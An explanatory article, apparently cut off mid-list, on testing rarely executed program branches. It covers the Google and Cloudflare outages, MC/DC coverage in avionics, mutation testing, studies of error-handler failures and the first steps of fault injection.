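# Coverage criteria and formal analysis for rarely executed program branches

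## Why tests miss rare branches

Coverage criteria and formal analysis are two families of methods for checking programs. A coverage criterion specifies which parts of a program the tests have to run. Formal analysis uses mathematics to work out what a program can do, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Both are especially useful for code that seldom runs, such as code that handles a failed network call or switches to a backup. Ordinary tests rarely reach this code, so a mistake in it can stay hidden for years until someone depends on it. Researchers now apply versions of these methods to plans that AI systems write, to the AI agents that carry out such plans, and to neural networks.

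### Two outages

On 12 June 2025, many of Google's online services began rejecting requests. Google (2025) reported on its status page that the disruption lasted three hours and affected dozens of products, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Cloud Storage. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report.

The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks each incoming request against the customer's permissions and quota. On 29 May Google added code for an extra quota check and released it region by region, a routine precaution that lets engineers stop a bad release before it spreads. The rollout did not expose the fault because the new code ran only after a particular policy change, and no such change came during that period. Two weeks later an automated update inserted a policy with blank fields, which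 Google's databases copied around the world within seconds. In every region Service Control ran the new code and followed a reference to data that did not exist (a "null pointer"). Nobody had written code to handle that case, so Service Control crashed, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had disabled the new check everywhere, using an off switch that had shipped with it. In some large regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. The usual remedy is to make each copy wait a random and growing interval before it tries again, but Google had not built that in. Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

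A feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have limited the damage. Google believes it would also have exposed the bug before customers encountered it, but that seems a little optimistic. The crash also required a policy with blank fields, so someone would have had to try one.

Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had a similar failure on 5 December 2025. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for roughly 28% of the web traffic the company serves. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security hole. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a filtering rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the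 killswitch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which triggers the evaluation of another set of rules.

The killswitch worked, and the system skipped the rule. A later line of code then tried to read the skipped rule's results, which did not exist, and failed. Nearly every request to the affected sites returned an error. The mistake had been in the code for many years, but no one had used the killswitch on the one kind of rule that would reveal it. There was also no gradual rollout to give warning, because the change went out through a system that reaches all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

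In both cases the faulty code was already in service, and a change to data or settings triggered the fault. Cloudflare's follow-up, *Code Orange*, traces this outage and another in November 2025 to code that worked only when its inputs were valid. Google (2026) describes a related case from 27 February 2026. A new setting in the safety filter for its Gemini language models opened code paths that certain requests then followed, and the disruption lasted almost two hours. Companies write such reports about failures their customers noticed, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. Studies of failures in distributed systems give better counts.

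### The parts of a program

The short function below works out how many requests a customer may still make.

```
1  def remaining(customer, used):
2      try:
3          limit = fetch_limit(customer)
4      except Timeout:
5          if backup_on and customer in saved:
6              limit = saved[customer]
7          else:
8              limit = 100
9      return max(limit - used, 0)
```

Line 3 requests the customer's limit from a server. If the server does not respond in time, execution jumps to the *error handler* on lines 4 to 8, which is code that runs when an operation reports a failure. The whole expression on line 5 is a *decision* made up of two *conditions*, `backup_on` and `customer in saved`. A condition is either true or false and contains no logical operators such as "and". The decision selects one of two *branches*, or alternative paths of execution. Line 6 uses a saved copy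 of the limit, and line 8 uses a default of 100. Both are *rare branches* if the server seldom times out.

A *path* is a route from the first line to the last. This function has three paths: the server answers, it times out and a saved copy is available, or it times out and the default applies. Plans have the same structure. In the instruction "ask the server for the limit, and if it does not answer, use the saved copy", the second half is a *contingency branch*, a part of the plan that someone carries out only if a stated problem occurs.

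*Structural coverage* is the share of a program's elements that a set of tests has run. If the server answers in every test, the tests run lines 3 and 9 but not lines 5, 6 and 8, so they cover two of five statements (40%) and one of three paths. Three tests, one for each path, would bring both figures to 100%. Those tests might still miss the case where `backup_on` is false, because a customer missing from the saved table is enough to reach line 8. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter criterion from avionics, is meant to close such gaps.

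None of these percentages shows that the function returned the right number. A tester needs a *test oracle* to check that, meaning any basis for judging whether a result is correct. It may be a person who knows the answer, a second program that computes it independently, or the rule that the program must not crash.

### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose that the server times out once in 100,000 calls, and that the testers leave timeouts to chance. Write *p* for the probability that a single test reaches the error handler. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability

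(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1/100,000 and *n* = 10,000, this comes to 0.905, so 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of never running the error handler. Even 100,000 tests, enough to reach it once on average, have a 37% chance of missing it.

To have a 95% chance of reaching the branch at least once, testers must run enough tests that the probability of missing it every time, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 tests. If the branch needs two independent events at once, each with that probability, the figure rises to 30 billion. In production, a service that handles ten million calls a day will run the error handler about a hundred times a day.

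The same equation shows how little a clean test record can prove. Let the unknown be the rate at which the program fails, and suppose that *n* independent runs produced no failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They look for the highest rate *u* that remains compatible with such a result, where α is the risk of error they will accept:

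(1 − *u*)ⁿ = α, and therefore *u* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

After *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate (*u* with α = 0.05) is about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large. This is called the "rule of three." Drug-safety specialists also rely on it, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

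Ten thousand runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. If an error handler is reached once in 100,000 runs and crashes every time, the program fails thirty times less often than that bound allows, so testers could report their result accurately and still ship an error handler that has never worked.

This reasoning assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble how people will use the program. The second assumption failed in both outages. During Google's rollout, no policy appeared that could trigger the new check, so *p* was zero. More traffic would not have helped, because (1 − 0)ⁿ equals 1 however large *n* becomes. Then a single update reached every region, and *p* rose from zero to nearly 1 within seconds.

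### Running a fault without noticing it

A test can execute a faulty line without causing a visible failure. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller list three steps that must occur in order before a fault causes one. An input must make the program execute the fault. The fault must then leave an error in the program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory. That error must then spread to an output. These steps are usually called execution, infection and propagation. Voas and Miller trace the model to work from 1984 and 1988.

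The function above can show all three. Suppose that on line 6 the programmer typed `old[customer]`, which reads last month's table, instead of `saved[customer]`. Backups are on, and the customer appears in both tables. Here are four tests:

| Server | Current limit | Last month's limit | Used | Returned | Correct | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 400 | The fault did not execute |
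| Times out | 500 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 400 | It executed, but the state was right |
| Times out | 500 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 0 | The state was wrong, but the output was right |
| Times out | 500 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 400 | Visible failure |

Three of the four tests run the faulty line, and a coverage tool counts all three equally, but only the last one exposes the mistake. In the third test, `limit` is 300 when it should be 500. The customer has used 600 requests, so the subtraction gives −300 instead of −100, and line 9 turns either value into zero. Voas and Miller call such an error "cancelled". They expect it most often where an operation maps many possible inputs onto few outputs, as line 9 does for every customer who is over the limit. They advise exposing more of such code's internal state, though this goes against the common view that a module should hide its workings. If the function had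 also reported `limit`, the third test would have caught the fault.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, turned the three steps into a way of estimating how well a program hides its faults. The procedure, as Voas and Miller describe it, goes through the program one location at a time:

1. For execution, run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches the location.
2. For infection, make a small deliberate change to the code there and count how often the program's state comes out different. In their example, 345 of 1,000 executions do, which gives 0.345.
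3. For propagation, stop the program just after the location, overwrite a variable with a random value, let it continue, and see whether the output changes. In their example it does in 3 runs out of 10, which gives 0.3.

With these illustrative numbers, if a branch runs once in 100,000 tests, the chance that one random test reveals a fault there is 1/100,000 × 0.345 × 0.3, or roughly one in a million. A 95% chance of seeing the fault then requires about 2.9 million tests. If testers force the timeout every time, the first factor becomes 1 and the number of tests required falls to 28. These estimates are rough because small edits and random values only approximate the mistakes programmers make, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters, and it is the main argument for forcing rare events instead of waiting for them.

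Voas and Miller also hoped to use their estimates to argue that a program has no faults. If a fault would cause frequent failures wherever it was in the program, then a long run of tests without failures is evidence that no fault exists. They called this argument a "squeeze play" and said they did not yet know whether industrial programs could meet its conditions. The argument fails for programs with rare branches. A fault cannot cause failures more often than its branch runs, so under random testing the estimate for code on a rare branch is always close to zero.

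### Reaching, judging and proving

It helps to keep three goals apart, because a method that achieves one of them may do nothing for the others.

A test must first reach the branch. For the example function, this means causing a timeout, either by making the server call fail on purpose or by working out which inputs lead to lines 6 and 8.

Someone must then judge whether the branch does the right thing. That would have been easy in the two outages, since a crash is plainly wrong. But another outage, at Cloudflare, began without a crash. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that requested a list of the blocks of internet addresses awaiting deletion. The request contained the flag `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as if the flag were absent, took the other branch, and returned a well-formed list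 of every block. The task began deleting them, and Cloudflare needed more than six hours to recover fully. Tests could have run both branches and still passed, unless one of them sent the empty flag and compared the list with the right answer. Cloudflare's engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a task running on its own.

The most demanding goal is to prove something about every input that reaches the branch. Tests can do this only for the smallest programs. If `limit` and `used` are 32-bit numbers, they can take about 18 billion billion combinations of values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years. A proof covers all the combinations at once, but it needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the code must or must not do. For line 6, the specification might be that whenever the server times out, backups are on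 and the customer is in the current table, the function returns the current limit minus the requests used, or zero if that is negative. The code with `old` in it could not have been proved to meet this specification.

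## Modified condition/decision coverage in avionics software

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a structural coverage criterion that the aviation industry uses for its most critical software. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. Chilenski and Miller, who worked at Boeing and the avionics maker Collins, described it in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994). They wanted confidence close to that of testing every combination of conditions, with far fewer tests. Testers must deliberately set up unusual situations to meet the criterion, which is its main value for rarely executed branches.

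### From single statements to all combinations

Suppose that an aircraft program decides when to switch on a backup pump:

```
if primary_failed and (pressure_low or manual_request):
    engage_backup()
```

The decision is A and (B or C), where A means the primary pump has failed, B means the pressure is low, and C means a pilot has made a manual request. TTF stands for a test in which A and B are true and C is false.

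Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for engineers and inspectors, rank the common criteria from weakest to strongest. For the pump they work out like this:

| Criterion | What the tests must do | A set that satisfies it | A mistake these tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | TTF | The backup always comes on |
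| Decision coverage | Make the decision true once and false once | TTF, FTF | The program checks only A |
| Condition/decision coverage | Also make each condition true once and false once | TTT, FFF | "Or" typed as "and" |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT | A misplaced bracket |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | All eight | A wrong pressure threshold |

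Condition/decision coverage is weaker than its name suggests, because two tests are enough to satisfy it here, and both would give the same results if the program checked only A, only B or only C.

Multiple condition coverage catches every mistake in the logic of a decision, but a decision with *n* independent conditions needs 2ⁿ tests. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of 20,256 Boolean expressions in the software of five avionics units from 1995. Two of the expressions had 36 conditions or more. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC can be achieved with 37 tests. Such large expressions are rare, however. 81% of the expressions had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

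### One decision worked in full

The definition used in aviation has four parts. The tests must use every point of entry and exit in the program, give every decision both outcomes, give every condition both values, and show that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision. The fourth part sets MC/DC apart. For the pump, the four tests give these results:

| Test | A: primary failed | B: pressure low | C: manual request | Backup engages |
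|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A caused the change. TTF and TFF isolate B in the same way, and TFT and TFF isolate C. Engineers call each of these an independence pair. Three of the four tests need a failed primary pump, which ordinary tests would seldom include. For the decision `backup_on and customer in saved` in the earlier example, MC/DC would require the missing test, with backups off and the customer in the table.

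More formally, let F be the decision and let *x* and *y* be two tests. They form an independence pair for condition *i* if

- *x*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ,
- F(*x*) ≠ F(*y*), and
- *x*ⱼ = *y*ⱼ for every other condition *j*.

To find where such pairs exist, engineers can use the Boolean difference, which Lee (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, writes as

∂F/∂*c*ᵢ = F(…, *c*ᵢ, …) ⊕ F(…, ¬*c*ᵢ, …).

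The symbol ¬ negates a condition, and ⊕ is true when its two sides differ. The expression is true wherever flipping condition *i* would flip the outcome. For the pump, it simplifies to "B or C" for condition A, "A and not C" for B, and "A and not B" for C. A test can therefore isolate B only if the primary has failed and nobody has made a request, so the only possible pair is TTF and TFF. C also has only one pair. A has three: TTF with FTF, TFT with FFT, and TTT with FTT.

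This definition requires at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions. If each test is drawn as a dot and a line joins the two tests of each pair, there are *n* lines, each of which flips a different condition. The lines cannot form a loop, because following it all the way round would flip each condition on it only once and so could not lead back to the starting test. Drawing *n* lines without a loop takes at least *n* + 1 dots.

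The four pump tests still miss some mistakes. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen use the same expression and tests to show what happens if a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (A and B) or C. A manual request then engages the backup even when the primary is healthy, but all four tests still pass. They also satisfy MC/DC for the incorrect version.

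Replacing FTF with FFT would have caught it, because FFT describes a manual request with a healthy primary, where the two versions disagree. The new set still has four tests and still satisfies MC/DC, since TFT and FFT isolate A. MC/DC therefore gives a tester no reason to prefer the new set to the original.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that MC/DC detected other mistakes more reliably. When they put a wrong variable in a decision with two conditions, seven of the eight possible test sets exposed the mistake through either a wrong result or a gap in coverage. The eighth missed it because the right and wrong variables had equal values in every test.

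MC/DC also does not cover what happens inside a condition. If a warning should come on above 2,500 feet, tests at 25 and 32,000 feet make the condition false and true, which satisfies MC/DC, but those tests would pass with almost any threshold in the code. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet.

### Conditions that appear twice

A tester cannot hold every other condition fixed when a condition appears more than once in a decision. Suppose the programmer writes the pump decision the long way, as (A and B) or (A and C). The logic is the same, but under the aviation standard, each appearance of A is a separate condition. The tester cannot change the first A without changing the second, because they are the same variable, and engineers call such conditions coupled.

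The strict version is *unique-cause MC/DC*. A looser version, *masking MC/DC*, lets other conditions change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. A false input to an "and" masks the other inputs, because the result is false whatever they are, and a true input to an "or" does the same. Formally, masking MC/DC drops the third rule above and requires instead that ∂F/∂*c*ᵢ be true in both tests.

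In the long version of the pump decision, TTF and FTF isolate the first A. Both copies of A change, but C is false, so the second bracket stays false and cannot cause the change in outcome. TFT and FFT isolate the second A. Any set that covers the long version must therefore include a test with a healthy primary and a manual request, which exposes the misplaced bracket. Covering the short version does not require this test, although the two versions are logically equivalent.

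*Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) reports that masking can also reduce the minimum number of tests from *n* + 1 to 2√*n*, rounded up. For (A or B) and (C or D), the four tests TFTF, FTFT, FFTF and TFFF are enough, while unique-cause MC/DC needs five. The saving depends on the shape of the decision, and there is none if a decision uses only "and" or only "or".

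In February 2001 a team of certification authorities agreed that masking should be acceptable for aviation software. Chilenski had compared the strict and masking versions and found no significant difference in the errors they detect, though Hayhurst and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet reviewed that work. The strict version can still be used most of the time. Lee reports that only 70 of the 20,256 expressions in the 1995 count contained a repeated condition.

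### How certification uses the measurement

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept its coverage levels. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
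| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Engineers are supposed to write their tests from the requirements, not work out from the code which tests MC/DC needs. They run the tests, check the results, and only then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official reasons for this order. Tests based on the code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. Someone who starts from the code also tends to accept whatever it returns as the right answer. In the earlier example, a tester who read `old[customer]` on line 6 might well have written a test that expects last month's limit.

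Testing against requirements alone is not enough either, because programs always contain structure that the requirements do not mention. Measuring coverage shows which parts of that structure the tests did not exercise.

The tests must include *robustness tests*, which feed in abnormal inputs such as values outside the permitted range, corrupted data from another system, and attempts to change mode when the requirements forbid it. Much of the error-handling code will run only in these tests, so whether the coverage measurement shows gaps in that code depends largely on how good the tests are.

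When it does find a gap, engineers have to explain it. DO-178B lists four possible causes:

| Cause | Example for the pump | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | The requirements mention manual requests, but no test makes one | Add a test based on the requirement |
| Missing requirement | A programmer added a check for a broken pressure sensor that no document mentions | Write the requirement, then test it |
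| Dead code | A leftover branch handles a sensor that no longer exists, and no input can reach it | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | A branch serves another aircraft model and is switched off here on purpose | Show that it cannot run by accident |

A coverage gap can also help engineers find an ordinary coding mistake. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is X and (Y xor Z), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer types Y in place of X. Four tests based on the requirement all return the right result despite the mistake. Those tests would have achieved full MC/DC on correct code, but they leave a gap on the faulty code. To fill it, an engineer has to go back to the requirement and should then notice the wrong letter.

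### The HETE-2 satellite

The aviation industry has long complained about the cost of MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey in which more than 75% of respondents called the requirement difficult to meet and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Companies seldom publish their test results, so people often look to satellite software for evidence of MC/DC's benefits.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested the attitude control software of HETE-2, a scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. The software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the satellite pointing the right way and moved it through ten modes, from tumbling after release to normal operation. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the software against its specification in a simulator, then measured coverage and wrote extra tests to fill the gaps.

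Most of the gaps were in error handling. The simulator had never produced a failed magnetometer, a data bus fault or an absurd voltage reading, so the code for those events had never run. Most of it worked when tested, but some did not. The code for a bad magnetometer value used an uninitialized pointer and crashed. Another routine discarded the data from every sun sensor if one of them reported a bus error. That made sense for a brief interruption, but if one sensor had failed permanently, the satellite would have kept ignoring the healthy ones.

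One error involved the satellite's four solar paddles. An early version of the software recorded their state as 0 or 1. A later version used one bit per paddle, so "all deployed" became 15, but several decisions still compared the value with 1. As a result, the software used the figures for folded paddles when calculating how the satellite would turn. The two sets of figures were so similar that nobody noticed the error in the simulator. Dupuy and Leveson found it because no test could make the condition true.

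The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Reaching MC/DC was not much harder than reaching decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition.

Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker criterion would not have been enough, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for measuring coverage at all. They found one problem only because MC/DC made them test the second condition in a decision, and they say it would have done no damage. Decision coverage could have exposed the more important paddle error, though they attribute this to the decision happening to contain an "or" where a similar one had an "and". They also studied only one program and asked for further studies. The case for running neglected error handlers is much stronger, since one of them crashed in this study.

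### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Larger studies need many faults, which researchers usually create by *mutation testing*. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built random suites from the tests of large Java programs and compared each suite's coverage with its mutation score. Larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants because they contain more tests. When they controlled for suite size, much of the correlation between coverage and fault detection disappeared. Papadakis and colleagues later reported a similar result for mutation scores and real bugs.

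These results are a good reason not to treat 90% coverage as a measure of test quality, but they are much less informative about rare branches. A test suite that never runs an error handler cannot expose a fault in it, yet the handler may be such a small share of the program that running it for the first time hardly changes the coverage percentage or the overall mutation score.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both studies in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using tests written by 11 language models, most of them from 2025 and since overtaken. They took 318 Java methods with known bugs and gave each model the buggy and corrected versions separately. This produced 8,268 test suites containing 101,123 tests.

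Coverage was a useful guide to which model's tests would catch bugs when the models had seen correct code, even among suites of equal size, but it became unreliable when they had seen buggy code and were supposed to find the bug. A likely reason, which also underlies the aviation rule about requirements, is that a model that reads faulty code may write a test that expects the faulty result. Such a test covers the code but passes despite the bug, and would fail if the bug were fixed.

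### Splitting a decision into parts

A programmer can make MC/DC easier to satisfy without changing what the program does:

```
request = pressure_low or manual_request
engage = primary_failed and request
```

Each line is now a separate decision because aviation rules apply MC/DC to assignments as well as to "if" statements. Three tests (TTF, FFT and TFF) are enough to isolate both conditions on each line. But only FFT includes a manual request, and in that test the primary is healthy and the backup stays off, so no test shows that a manual request can engage the backup. The one-line version would have required TFT, in which a manual request does engage the backup.

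In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) measured how program structure affects MC/DC testing on four real avionics systems. They produced two equivalent versions of each system, one with long decisions and one with the decisions split up, and generated tests to satisfy MC/DC on each. The long versions needed between 125% and 1,567% more tests. On the long versions, the tests generated for the split versions achieved only 13% to 68% MC/DC and found between 18% and 99% fewer faults than the tests generated for the long versions.

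Programmers split decisions to make them readable or to avoid repeating a calculation, not necessarily to reduce the number of tests required. Gay and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the program as it is and measuring coverage on a version in which a tool has recombined the decisions. This requires many of the useful tests that splitting the decisions had left out.

*Observable MC/DC*, which several of the same researchers helped develop, addresses the problem by requiring the effect of each condition to pass through later statements to an output that a tester can see. Ordinary MC/DC checks that effect only as far as the decision's outcome. In test FFT, the manual request changes `request`, but the healthy primary masks the change on the next line, so the test does not count toward coverage of C. The tester has to add TFT, however the programmer arranged the lines. Tests are harder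 to find under this criterion because each must carry a condition's effect through all the code between the decision and the output.

### Faults that tests run but do not notice

An effect that reaches an output goes unnoticed if no test checks that output. Mutation testing can reveal such gaps. For the pump, a tool might move the brackets to produce (A and B) or C. The original four tests would all pass on this mutant, which shows that the test set is incomplete. Adding FFT would detect the mutant.

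Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, applied the idea to branches in 11 open-source Java projects. For each branch outcome that the tests cover, their tool, Veritas, forces the program to take the other branch and reruns the tests that reached that point. It counts the tests as checking the outcome only if one of them now fails and it can trace the failure to the forced change. For 18% of the covered outcomes, the program could take the wrong branch without any test failing.

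The researchers examined 22 of those cases and found that about a third were harmless because they left the program's results unchanged. Half needed a new input, and a stricter check on the existing result would not have helped. Still, code that depended on unchecked outcomes was 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to contain an undetected artificial fault than code that depended on checked ones.

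Veritas leaves out jumps caused by exceptions. In the earlier function, it would test the choice between the saved copy and the default, but not the jump into the handler when the server times out. Its figures therefore provide little evidence about whether tests would detect a program's failure to enter its error handlers.

### Handlers that nobody wrote

Coverage and mutation testing cannot show that a branch is missing. Google's tests could have covered every condition in Service Control without exposing the crash on blank fields.

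Defenders of the aviation process can answer that missing behaviour should be found through the requirements. If a requirement says what to do with an incomplete policy, a test based on it will fail until somebody writes the code. A robustness test with a blank field would also have exposed the problem, since a crash is recognisable as a failure without a detailed requirement.

That answer is correct but incomplete, because somebody still has to think of the blank field. The HETE-2 software checked for bus errors, clock errors and impossible voltages, but its specification mentioned none of these checks, which suggests that the people who write requirements can be worse than programmers at anticipating such cases. If both groups overlook the same event, full MC/DC does not reveal the omission.

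### Tools and automatic test generation

For years, engineers bought specialised tools such as VectorCAST and LDRA to measure MC/DC. Several compilers now include this measurement. Kvalsvik, who wrote GCC's version, dates the change to 2019, when the Green Hills compiler added it. Clang added it in 2023 and GCC in 2024.

GCC adds instructions that record whether each condition was true or false each time a decision runs. It then excludes any condition that was masked. In the pump test TFF, for example, B and C are both false, so changing A would not change the outcome. GCC excludes A and counts only the false values of B and C. Coverage is complete once GCC has counted both values for every condition.

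Compilers also rearrange programs to make them faster, which can make coverage measurements inaccurate. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, tested a decision with two conditions, for which a correct report should list four outcomes, true and false for each condition. With optimisation on, GCC 15.2 merged the conditions and listed only two outcomes. Clang 22.1 listed all four because it adds its recording instructions before it optimises. When they rewrote the decision in an equivalent form, such as with a bitwise operator, neither compiler reported the original obligation as missing. Weiss and Schulz work for a company that sells a different way of measuring coverage, but they published their test programs and commands so others can check the result.

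Other recent work generates the tests. For a decision with *n* conditions, Lee's method builds a table of exactly *n* + 1 tests from the decision's structure, without listing all 2ⁿ combinations. It achieved full unique-cause MC/DC on all 25 decisions tested, which had between 5 and 26 conditions, and took a fraction of a second each time. A method based on a general-purpose constraint solver was faster still, but it needed 6.6 extra tests on average and fell short of full coverage on two decisions. The comparison somewhat favors Lee's method, which works only when no condition repeats, because 15 of the 25 decisions came from a collision-avoidance system and the researchers had rewritten them to meet this restriction.

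Conditions in a decision can also constrain one another. Pressure cannot be both below 30 and above 100, for example, so a truth table that satisfies MC/DC may contain tests that cannot be run. *EQ-Robin* (2025) addresses this by generating several minimal test sets, so that at least one may avoid the impossible combinations.

Language models can write whole tests, including the expected results, but engineers need a way to decide which to keep. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes two approaches at Meta. One system accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. This is sensible for guarding against future mistakes, but it discards any test that fails because the program is already wrong. The other system creates mutants that represent a particular kind of fault and generates tests to kill them, which is a more demanding goal than running the code.

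To turn a table of truth values into a test, a tester has to create the conditions it lists. If "primary failed" is true in the table, for example, the tester has to make the pump fail or send the program the signals that a failed pump would produce.

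## Forcing errors to test exception handlers

In Java and Python, an operation usually reports a failure by raising an exception, which interrupts normal execution and passes control to the nearest error handler written for it. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause such failures to see what the handler does. This is worthwhile mainly because bad handlers have turned many minor errors into major outages.

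### A study of 198 failures

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 failures in five systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They drew the failures at random from serious bug reports that developers had confirmed, and reproduced 73. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

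In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had noticed a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. The catastrophic ones break down as follows:

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | HBase deleted the record of a table region, failed to create its replacements, logged the error and lost the data |
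| The handler caught too many kinds of exception and shut everything down | 8% | A glitch in one HDFS server stopped every storage node |
| The handler contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% | Jobs hung across a 4,000-machine MapReduce cluster |
| The handler needed knowledge of the system to get right, but failed whenever it ran | 23% | HBase shut down on an exception that no test had ever raised |
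| The handler failed only in circumstances that nobody had foreseen | 34% | HDFS believed false reports of damaged data |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% | A bug switched off the caching of address look-ups |

Yuan and colleagues call the mistakes in the first three rows (35% in all) trivial because a reviewer could spot them without understanding the system. For the 23% in the fourth row, any test that ran the handler would have exposed the fault, so even statement coverage would have been enough.

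Most of the 198 failures also took few resources to reproduce. Of these failures, 98% needed no more than three machines, and 77% could be reproduced by a unit test, which exercises a small piece of the program. It was harder to know what to try, because 77% of the failures needed more than one event, such as a file write followed by a lost connection, and in most of those the order mattered.

The percentages are shares of catastrophic failures. Because working handlers don't generate bug reports, the study cannot show what share of handlers are faulty. The sample is also small. The 35% figure rests on 17 failures, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 23% to 50%. HBase supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic cases, and other kinds of software may differ. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study that attributed 36% of high-impact failures in IBM's MVS operating system to faulty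 error recovery, far below 92%.

### Three rules for finding bad handlers

Yuan and colleagues turned the trivial mistakes into a tool called Aspirator, which inspects Java programs without running them. It issues a warning if a handler

1. is empty or only writes to a log,
2. catches a broad class of exceptions and shuts the program down, or
3. contains the word "TODO" or "FIXME".

An empty handler is sometimes harmless because the code just after it deals with the problem. Aspirator recognises simple cases of this and does not report them.

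Aspirator found 121 bugs in nine distributed systems with a total of 36,745 handlers. It also found 379 "bad practices", whose consequences the researchers could not determine, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the findings to the developers, who fixed 73, confirmed 70 more and rejected 17. The 143 fixed or confirmed findings are the best evidence for Aspirator's rules. Yuan and colleagues calculate that Aspirator could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems they studied, but they had derived the rules from those same failures.

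They then ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers, which they had added just to make the program compile.

A handler can satisfy all three rules and still be wrong. In the earlier quota function, Aspirator would not flag a handler that reads last month's table, `old`, instead of `saved`. Finding that mistake requires running the handler.

### How to inject a fault

Ordinary tests already raise some exceptions. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, monitored the test suites of 25 Python systems and found that 21.4% of the 5,372 methods the tests ran raised at least one exception. The median method in this group raised an exception in one call in ten. One method in Pylint, a code checker, raised a single exception in 1.28 million calls, while one in the web framework Flask raised exceptions in 98% of its calls because it uses them to detect that a file lies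 outside a folder. The study could count only exceptions that occurred, so it could not distinguish methods that cannot fail from methods whose errors the tests never triggered.

Fault injection fills such gaps in five steps:

1. List every call that can fail. The quota function has one, `fetch_limit`, which asks a server for the customer's limit.
2. Choose an error for it to return, such as a timeout.
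3. Force that error at one execution point, meaning one particular call at one particular moment. If the call sits in a loop, the tester may want only the third pass to fail.
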